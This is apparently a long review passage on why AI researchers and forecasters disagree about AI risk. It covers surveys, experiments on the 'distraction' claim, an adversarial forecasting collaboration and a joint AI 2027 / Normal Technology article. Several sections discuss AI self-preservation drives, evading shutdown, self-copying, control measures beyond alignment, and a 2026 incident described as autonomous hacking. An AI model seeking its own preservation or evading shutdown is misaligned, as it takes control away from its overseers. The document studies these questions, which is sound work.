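Responses are similarly spread when people can choose three risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three kinds of risk out of 24 that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. If they had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. Weapons and cyberattacks received the most, at 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). AI with dangerous capabilities received 21.6%. It would be hard to pick out two opposed camps from these totals, but the totals alone can't rule them out, since each camp might have chosen its own three risks.

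Researchers who share a worry may still disagree about what to do. In the December 2024 wave, 34% said they would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI progress were faster, 34% if it were slower, and 29% if it kept its current pace, though 72% wanted more research on AI safety. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Opinion may have shifted between the two surveys, but they asked different questions, which may explain part of the difference.

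### Tools and agents

None of these surveys shows why researchers differ. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out by asking about the beliefs behind people's concern. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, along with about 100 doctoral students and some 20 LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, which also funded the survey. Of the 111 people who responded, two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety.

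Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews. Five of the statements show where the groups differ.

| Statement | Agree, all respondents | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
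| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Most respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (78% in Field's abstract, 77% in the results). But 43% thought that such risks were generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements if everyone answered both. The two views are consistent, because a researcher might think that the public debate exaggerates the danger and that people who build AI should still take it seriously.

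Field finds that beliefs about AI tend to cluster into two views. People with the "controllable tool" view think that AI is like other software, that people can turn it off, that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated, and that developers should build AGI soon. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view think that advanced AI is more like a new species, that it will develop a drive to preserve itself, and that developers should be cautious.

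These are groups of correlated beliefs, not two groups of people. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25, and at 0.25 one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many respondents could therefore hold some beliefs from each set. On average, safety researchers also differ from academics much more about the off switch than about whether AI will want to preserve itself. Finding groups of people would require sorting respondents by their whole pattern of answers. Bao, Calice and Brossard did this in a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise. The largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI.

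The comparison with safety researchers also rests on very few people. Only seven of them seem to have rated the statements, since all nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh, rounded to two decimals.

### Why the less worried know fewer safety terms

Field also asked respondents how well they knew four concepts from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal will tend to seek certain intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (correlation −0.23). Of those who knew "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

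Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. For example, someone who has never considered that a machine might resist being switched off has little reason to doubt that switching it off would work. If Field is right, much of the disagreement would be only apparent, and explaining the research could remove it.

The link could also run the other way, with people who already fear AI reading about it, joining fellowships and learning the vocabulary, while people who find the idea implausible stop reading before they reach the technical terms. Recruiting safety researchers from a fellowship builds some of this selection into the sample. The seven gave the statement about the off switch an average of 1.29, which is too low for any of them to have agreed with it. If all seven knew the term "scalable oversight", leaving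 them out would raise the 15% to perhaps 22%. That is still well below 41%, but it would be based on answers from fewer than 20 people.

Some respondents accepted an idea without knowing the term for it. Although 63% were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, so at least 14% must have accepted roughly that idea without knowing its name. A sceptic could also turn the argument from ignorance around. Field found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so the sceptic could claim that they worry because they don't understand how present systems work.

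An experiment within the survey partly tested whether ignorance caused the scepticism. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. If ignorance was the cause, the warnings should have raised concern. Concern rose slightly, but too little to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people continued past this stage, about 22 for each reading, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes of reading also would not give anyone a thorough knowledge of the field. The result leaves both explanations open, and both may be partly right.

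The survey provides little direct evidence about the present-focused position, because Field did not recruit AI ethicists as a group and none of the nine statements concerned discrimination, surveillance or labour. Some respondents raised these subjects unprompted. One wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another thought the main misconception about catastrophe was to expect it from rogue AI rather than from slow harm to society. This respondent's view is close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis.

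### The distraction claim as an argument

Even if many people hold both concerns, one could still crowd out the other. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial). Timnit Gebru called warnings of AI doomsday a diversion the same year, and did so again in 2026. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstruct this argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews.

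1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation, lets AI companies frame public debate around future risks, and leads politicians to aim their proposals at future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

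The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the fear. More money for AI could also pay for work on either near-term or long-term harms. Executives are prominent in policy discussions, as they are in other industries, where they have usually played down the risks of their products. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies steer debate towards future harms. Google's chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline when the company's image generator produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures. Among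 politicians, they cite Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

They also reject the second premise, because attention and resources are not always zero-sum. Concern about extinction can lead people to consider many ways AI might do damage. But they accept that there may be some trade-offs, since cleaning bias out of a training dataset, for example, might do nothing to reduce existential risk. They conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported".

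One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Another, Carina Prunkl, questioned the division into two camps in her work with Whittlestone. Critics of the existential-risk debate might choose other examples. Google withdrew its image generator because of a public embarrassment, which shows that the company cares about its brand but doesn't show what its lobbyists discuss in private.

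Swoboda and colleagues also allow that there could be some distraction, and a critic could reply that the argument needed only some. The remaining dispute is about how much there is, which their conclusion doesn't address. It also matters whose attention is at issue, since a newspaper reader, a foundation and a parliament have different limits on what they can attend to.

### Testing the claim on newspaper readers

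In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim on individual members of the public. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, recruited through the survey platform Prolific and balanced by gender and political ideology. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 from Britain and 1,500 from the United States, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part more than once.

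In each experiment, the researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductory texts, one group about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

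Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how serious it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately about likelihood within ten years and about impact. The third experiment included all three measures. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the experiments, including the distraction hypothesis, before collecting data.

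The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines raised (positive numbers) or lowered (negative numbers) each rating. With so many hypotheses, some results will look significant by chance, so the last column gives P values adjusted for multiple tests. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
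| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
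| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines clearly made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate risks, the ratings for those risks should have fallen. Six of the seven ratings rose, although only one rise was significant after adjustment.

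The exception is the rated impact of immediate risks in the second experiment, which fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly misses significance after adjustment. The drop fits one version of the distraction claim fairly well, in which reading about extinction can make a biased algorithm seem less serious but no less likely. But it did not recur in the larger third experiment, where the effect was slightly positive. The published figures for that experiment imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the earlier one is unlikely there.

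Participants in every group also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Since existential harms include the end of humanity, this suggests that people didn't use the scale to compare numbers of deaths. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that vary together, separated existential from immediate risks. Participants saw the two as different subjects, but that doesn't mean different people worried about each.

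Hoes and Gilardi's title is more definite than their results section, which reports no consistent evidence of distraction. The online essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, saying that Hoes checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true". Hoes is more cautious in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

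Caution about these results is justified. The participants read five headlines once, whereas the critics complain about years of news coverage. The control group read nothing, so some of the effects may come from reading about AI at all rather than from reading about extinction. The main results also use separate ratings, so a participant could give every risk a ten without having to choose between them. The first two experiments included ranking questions, which are closer to what the critics have in mind, but the third, meant to check the earlier results, did not.

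### Money, legislation and news coverage

Institutions have to choose between near-term and long-term AI issues even when individuals can care about both. A legislator can't spend the same afternoon on a bill about superintelligence and one about hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes individuals from institutions. It argues that Hoes and Gilardi's finding is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise, regulation and agenda-setting. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

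There is much less data on institutions than on individuals. For policy, Swoboda and colleagues cite Newsom's bills and President Biden's executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. They concede that the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023 emphasised existential risk, but compare it to a climate summit that concentrates on global warming rather than local air pollution. These examples show that governments can act on present harms while people talk about extinction, but not how much more governments would have done without that talk.

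Swoboda and colleagues report that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive money and that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew. Growth in absolute terms does not rule out distraction. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 articles about AI in one year, 40 of them about present harms, and 300 the next year, 60 of them about present harms. Coverage of present harms has risen by half, but its share has fallen from 40% to 20%. Extinction stories displaced coverage of present harms only if the newspaper would otherwise have printed more about those harms, and not if the extra articles took space from sport.

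A better test would measure how people or institutions divide a fixed amount of money or time. Researchers could compare how a foundation with a constant budget divided its grants, or how a parliamentary committee divided its hearings, before and after it became interested in existential risk. They could also ask legislators' staff to allocate a limited number of hours after reading one kind of briefing or the other. Without such evidence, the distraction claim remains unproven, though plausible for institutions with fixed budgets.

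Campaigners have found that talking about present harms can help draw attention to AI as a whole. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for a campaigning foundation, a communications agency and a policy institute, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They say concern rises more when messages are about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. If they are right, people who mainly fear extinction have a practical reason to publicise present harms. Critics might still object if the campaigners raised these harms only to win support for different laws.

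### A survey of both communities

No published survey seems to have sampled both research communities and measured their credences, standards of evidence and values separately. Several have done part of this. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports a survey of 120 AI experts and 400 American voters about 18 scenarios, ranging from discrimination to existential risks. Respondents rated the likelihood and impact of each scenario separately, but by design the survey did not distinguish short-term from long-term risks. Field's survey included safety researchers but not ethicists as a group. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed some social scientists who study AI but did not compare them with safety researchers. Forecasting panels collect careful probabilities, though from a different mix of people.

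Without that separation, a researcher's answer that extinction is not a priority could reflect any of the three. A survey could distinguish them by asking researchers for a probability, then which findings would change it, and then how they would divide a budget given set probabilities for both harms. Differences in the answers to the last question would mostly reflect values, since everyone would be working from the same probabilities.

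Asking each community to guess the other's answers would also help. Safety researchers may underestimate how many ethicists see some danger in advanced AI, and ethicists may overestimate how many safety researchers regard bias as trivial. Comparing the guesses with the real answers would directly measure, for the first time, how much of the disagreement comes from false beliefs about the other side.

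## Structured exchanges between people who disagree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran an adversarial collaboration between opponents in the AI debate. In this kind of project, people who disagree describe each other's positions and decide together what evidence would bring them closer. The institute wanted to explain a result from its forecasting tournament the year before, in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts across many subjects. The two groups had exchanged arguments for months, but neither had persuaded the other much.

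### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe this smaller, more intensive second attempt. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, whom they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended the first candidates for the concerned group.

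For eight weeks the participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks each sceptic also had a video call with a concerned participant, usually with a moderator. On these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for the points on which their disagreement depended. The sceptics read essays arguing for concern and questioned specialists from organisations such as DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

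The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. Over the two months, the median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. At the end, the highest estimate among sceptics (2%) was still below the lowest among concerned participants (2.4%).

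Even the fall from 25% to 20% seems to owe little to the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six pointed to the response of governments and the public to AI, which was growing quickly because OpenAI had just released GPT-4. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared, which could have come from the discussion. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025) later presented the study in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

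The sceptics were not AI ethics researchers, and the crux questions did not cover biased software or how to divide research money. The study therefore tests only the part of the dispute between the present-focused and future-focused positions that concerns how probable a catastrophe is. The organisers also chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap between the medians doesn't show how far apart any wider population is. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which prefers to work on the developments with the largest effects, recommended participants and reading material, and the rules made its researchers the judges of whether AI had caused a catastrophe. If this biased the exchange, it was presumably towards concern, which makes it more notable that the sceptics hardly changed their views.

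Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting gap: the groups did not understand each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they differed in outlook on matters well beyond AI.

### Understanding without agreement

At the end of the project, participants wrote down the best arguments on both sides, and the summaries matched well. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought extinction would take many steps, that killing every human would be hard, and that the case for worry was mostly theoretical. The sceptics could list the other group's points about rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment and the commercial pressure on AI companies to be careless. The clearest mismatch was over the argument that people should prepare for an extreme danger even if it is unlikely. Many more sceptics than concerned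 participants thought this was one of the best arguments for concern, though people who put the danger at 25% don't need it.

These results count against Field's suggestion that scepticism comes largely from unfamiliarity with safety research. The typical sceptic spent the equivalent of two working weeks on the subject, and the group could state the argument about instrumental convergence, but its median rose by only 0.02 percentage points. But Field's respondents were mostly machine-learning academics, who might respond differently to more reading.

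A person can also summarise an argument without fully understanding it, and some participants complained that the other side still misunderstood them. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics, and one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" when they present it but "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems the better word, because the study had only 22 people and no comparison group that made forecasts without discussion.

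### How to score a crux

People often call an event a crux if it would shock them, however unlikely it is. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted questions that would probably teach people something, so they weighted each possible change of mind by its probability. One of their measures, value of information, applies to a single person. Suppose Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and the chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown at 35%. If AI does show this, she would raise her forecast of catastrophe to 28%, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 15.7%. Learning the answer would give her only about 2% of the information she could get from an oracle that knew whether the catastrophe would happen, even though the question sounds important.

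The other measure, value of discrimination, is how much closer the answer to a question would bring two people, on average. The best question by this measure was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the score for the median pair on this question, two participants with the aliases Blake and Yael.

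| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that METR finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

The geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds gives a single probability of 22.2% for the finding. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the logarithmic measure of disagreement, the reduction is 5.35%. A positive finding would widen the gap between Blake and Yael. The expected gap shrinks because METR is more likely not to find the abilities, which would reassure Yael.

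The improvement is small because, with any crux, nobody can reasonably expect to change their own mind in a particular direction. If they did, they should change it already. Weighted by Yael's own 31.5% probability, Yael's two possible forecasts average 22.9%, which is Yael's starting forecast. The gap shrinks on average only because Blake considers the finding less likely than Yael does, which lowers the combined probability.

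A crux can close most of the gap between two people only if they strongly disagree about how likely an event is and agree that the risk depends almost entirely on whether it happens. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine a pair who both think extinction very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. One gives that growth a 1% chance and the other 44%. Learning whether that growth happens would remove almost all of their disagreement. The typical pair in the study had no such question, although the METR question would remove 23% of the disagreement between one sceptic and one concerned participant.

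The sceptics' low forecasts also limited how much they could expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot, without being inconsistent, give more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%.

### What could happen by 2030

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes and collected forecasts on the most promising ones. The table shows each group's median forecasts for six of these cruxes. The medians in a row can come from different people, so a group's forecasts for "yes" and "no" need not average out to its overall forecast.

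| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: sceptics / concerned | Sceptics' risk of catastrophe: if yes / if no | Concerned group's risk of catastrophe: if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 1% / 25% | 1.00% / 0.10% | 25% / 22.8% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 5% / 30% | 1.00% / 0.02% | 28% / 16.7% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% / 20% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 6% / 32.4% |
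| Two major powers declare war on each other, for at least a year | 2% / 11.5% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 40% / 18.9% |
| The US government requires testing of AI before release | 10% / 80% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 21% / 21% |
| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 20% / 10% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 20% / 23.8% |

The groups disagreed about the near future, but mostly about events that would not settle the larger question. They were furthest apart on mandatory testing, which would not change either group's median. Neither would faster economic growth, another popular subject in debates about AI. The sceptics gave testing laws a low probability, even though one of their main arguments was that society would respond well to danger. They may have expected governments to act once AI did serious harm, but doubted that AI would cause such harm by 2030.

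For each group, the most informative question to be resolved before 2030 was whether people like its own members would change their minds. If leading alignment researchers became less worried, the median sceptic would not change their estimate, but the median concerned participant would change theirs a lot. Learning the answer to this question would therefore increase disagreement on average, by about 10% for the median pair. The concerned member of that pair would fall from 30% to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and rise to 33.8% if they did not. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were probably treating a change of mind by people they trusted as a sign of convincing new evidence, and were not simply following the crowd.

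It is hard to know how reliable these forecasts are. Participants spent only about ten minutes on most of them. One question concerned two successive AI disasters, the second larger than the first. In a quick forecast, the median concerned participant said such disasters would raise the risk of catastrophe to 37%. When the organisers asked for an hour's work on the same question, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. People may also mispredict their own reactions. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but several later lowered them because policymakers were paying attention.

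### Agreement over a thousand years

The gap became much smaller when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They also gave similar chances that, within 1,000 years, AI would cause human extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

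| When severe damage first occurs | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in this period | 70% | 60% |

The sceptics expected danger to arrive later, for several reasons. Some thought that AI would need much better robots to gain power over the physical world, or that a long tail of important tasks would still require people. The median sceptic also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, while the median in the concerned group was 4%. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

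Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as substantial evidence that the groups agree more about the long run. But the similar totals of 30% and 40% reflect different fears. For the period before 2100, the concerned group's median forecasts for three routes to extinction add up to 15.5%, while the sceptics' add up to 0.06%. (Medians don't strictly add, but the gap is too large for that to matter.) Extinction therefore makes up a large part of the concerned group's expected damage and almost none of the sceptics'. The sceptics were more worried about one outcome, giving a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 2%. A person could share this worry without being a present-focused researcher or expecting AI to take over.

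A reader commenting on the institute's online summary found the emphasis on extinction confusing. The reader largely shared the concerned group's probabilities, but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. The reader also asked whether AI would "displace" humans if people took the advice of AI systems that really served their interests. Different answers to that question could account for some of the 405 years between the two medians. But the groups were also far apart on the much plainer question of whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, which the median sceptic put at 1% and the median concerned participant at 32%.

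### Different starting points

The remaining explanation is that the two groups see the world differently. The sceptics started from the observation that big changes usually take a long time, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. In 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a summary of an interview with Karger, the sceptics also seem more confident that the world can withstand shocks, and the two groups differ on how well they expect people to coordinate.

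Both groups doubted outcomes that depend on a long chain of events. Sceptics thought many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants thought many things would have to go right for it to survive. One participant called these "default-success" and "default-failure" reasoning. Multiplying probabilities, as sceptics like to do, can't settle which default is correct, because the same method gives a low probability of survival if survival depends on many conditions.

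Rosenberg and colleagues don't know where these starting points come from, but they suggest professional training, personality and social incentives as possible causes. They noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines. That may reflect a difference in character, or superforecasters may just be used to forecasting for projects like this one. The evidence for deep differences in outlook comes mostly from reading the participants' comments, whereas the first three explanations were tested with forecasts or surveys.

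### Low probabilities and agreement about action

Several sceptics thought their own forecasts were alarmingly high. One wrote that a 1% risk was a high risk, and another described the overall danger as "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". A third saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die. Those probabilities are close to the two groups' medians for that outcome, so this sceptic could have accepted the concerned group's policies without accepting its forecasts.

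Agreement of this kind has limits. Suppose a programme would remove 1% of the risk of a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people. It would save 96,000 lives in expectation at the median sceptic's final forecast of 0.12%, and 16 million at the concerned group's 20%. If the sceptic and a member of the concerned group both wanted to save as many lives as possible, both would support the programme if it cost very little. But if the same money could save 500,000 lives for certain, the sceptic would spend it on that, while the concerned person would still fund the programme. The size of a risk therefore matters much more for expensive measures than for cheap ones. Someone with a probability threshold, such as the sceptic who treated 1% and 25% alike, might not make this distinction.

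The study did not ask participants how they would spend money or which laws they supported. The sceptics' remarks therefore show only that some of them connected a low probability with a need for action, and the policy forecasts do not show what participants wanted. The median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 9% if an enforced international agreement paused AI research for at least six months, and at about 22% if none did. Part of that difference might come from the pause itself, and part from other conditions in a world where countries reached such an agreement. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants took both into account, and they warn against reading the numbers as judgements about whether a policy works.

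### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

A later exchange did deal directly with policy. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop on the future of AI. There, Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and an AI 2027 author tried to find near-term questions on which people strongly disagreed, but to their surprise they could not. Carlini then drafted a joint article, and he and the others revised it until Kapoor, Narayanan and three AI 2027 authors all accepted it. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

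The article defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both groups think AI will be a normal technology until then, but that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They expect it not to arrive before 2029, although the AI 2027 authors agree "only barely". They also agree that AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

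| Subject | What both groups accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | AI may outscore experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much such scores reveal about real work |
| Everyday tasks | In 2029 AI may still sometimes fail to book a flight correctly | Whether people will fix such faults within about ten years or much later |
| Jobs | Before strong AGI, people will mostly move to other tasks | Whether humans will still outperform AI in many jobs in 50 years |
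| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, and nobody should rely on it as the only protection | Whether other controls can hold AI that is far more capable than people |
| Automated AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether automating research would lead to rapid progress |

Much of the agreement about the future is only that something could happen. Two people can easily agree that AI might saturate a benchmark or might fail to book a flight, while giving the event very different probabilities. The forecast that the world in early 2029 "will probably still look basically like it does today" is stronger, since it could turn out wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much of the disagreement each of their cruxes would remove, but nobody can do this for the shared forecasts because the article doesn't give probabilities for them.

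The two sides agree more on policy. Both already favoured transparency rules and whistleblower protection, and they also want independent auditors to examine models during and after training, governments to hire people who understand the technology, and safeguards for outside researchers. They think nobody should give present AI systems autonomous control of data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. They recommend treating every system as possibly misaligned, even if tests have found no problem. The AI 2027 authors think people may eventually hand important decisions to AI, once somebody has rigorously shown that it is safe.

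Like the 2023 study, this exchange left out most of what concerns present-focused researchers. None of the agreed points is about discrimination, surveillance or the treatment of workers, although Narayanan and Kapoor have written about such harms at length. One agreed point is that the spread of AI through the economy is "generally good". Critics of how hospitals, courts and employers already use AI would probably want to know which products are good, and for whom, before agreeing.

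### Why a middle ground is hard to find

Before the joint article came out, Narayanan and Kapoor explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why they doubted that people could combine their view with AI 2027. They consider each view a coherent account of how technology changes society, so someone who takes parts from both may contradict themselves. They also deny being at the sceptical end of a scale. They think their expectations about AI's effect on work are higher than those of many economists who study the subject.

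This is compatible with the failed search for near-term disagreements, because two theories can predict nearly the same events for several years and still describe different causes. AI 2027 predicts that progress will speed up dramatically once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main obstacles lie outside the systems, in the slow work of learning from real use and changing institutions, and that a better-designed system cannot remove them. If both sides expect AI research to remain partly manual for the next few years, events in those years won't show which side is right.

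Narayanan and Kapoor slightly weaken their own warning in the same essay by writing that their arguments about the economy hardly overlap with their arguments about safety, and that a reader can coherently accept one set without the other. Someone could therefore hold a position between the two views without obvious contradiction, expecting AI to spread slowly through the economy but still believing that advanced systems will escape every control except alignment.

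Narayanan and Kapoor also give an example of an argument that went wrong. They had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Scott Alexander replied that evolution had never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so there was no reason to think they had reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had been comparing AI with people who use tools, including AI, and that biology doesn't determine what such people can do. Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because Alexander was writing about the limits of human brains, not of teams with software. The rest is about a forecast, which researchers can test by having AI and trained teams answer the same questions.

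Narayanan and Kapoor prefer moderated conversations to written replies, and had taken part in eight to ten over the previous year. The participants talk in private and edit the text before publication, which makes it easier to ask naive questions. Narayanan and Kapoor also think agreeing on policy matters more than agreeing on beliefs. They expect that even the easy measures will be hard to get adopted, and they see little hope for more radical ones if the easy ones fail.

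### The forecasts and the events of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 resembles several events that participants in the 2023 study had to imagine. One question was whether developers would try to disable or destroy a system that had cost at least $10 million after it showed "power-seeking behavior". The list of such behaviour includes autonomous hacking, so the attack meets that part of the description. Whether it settles the question depends on whether stopping a test, which leaves the model intact, counts as disabling a system.

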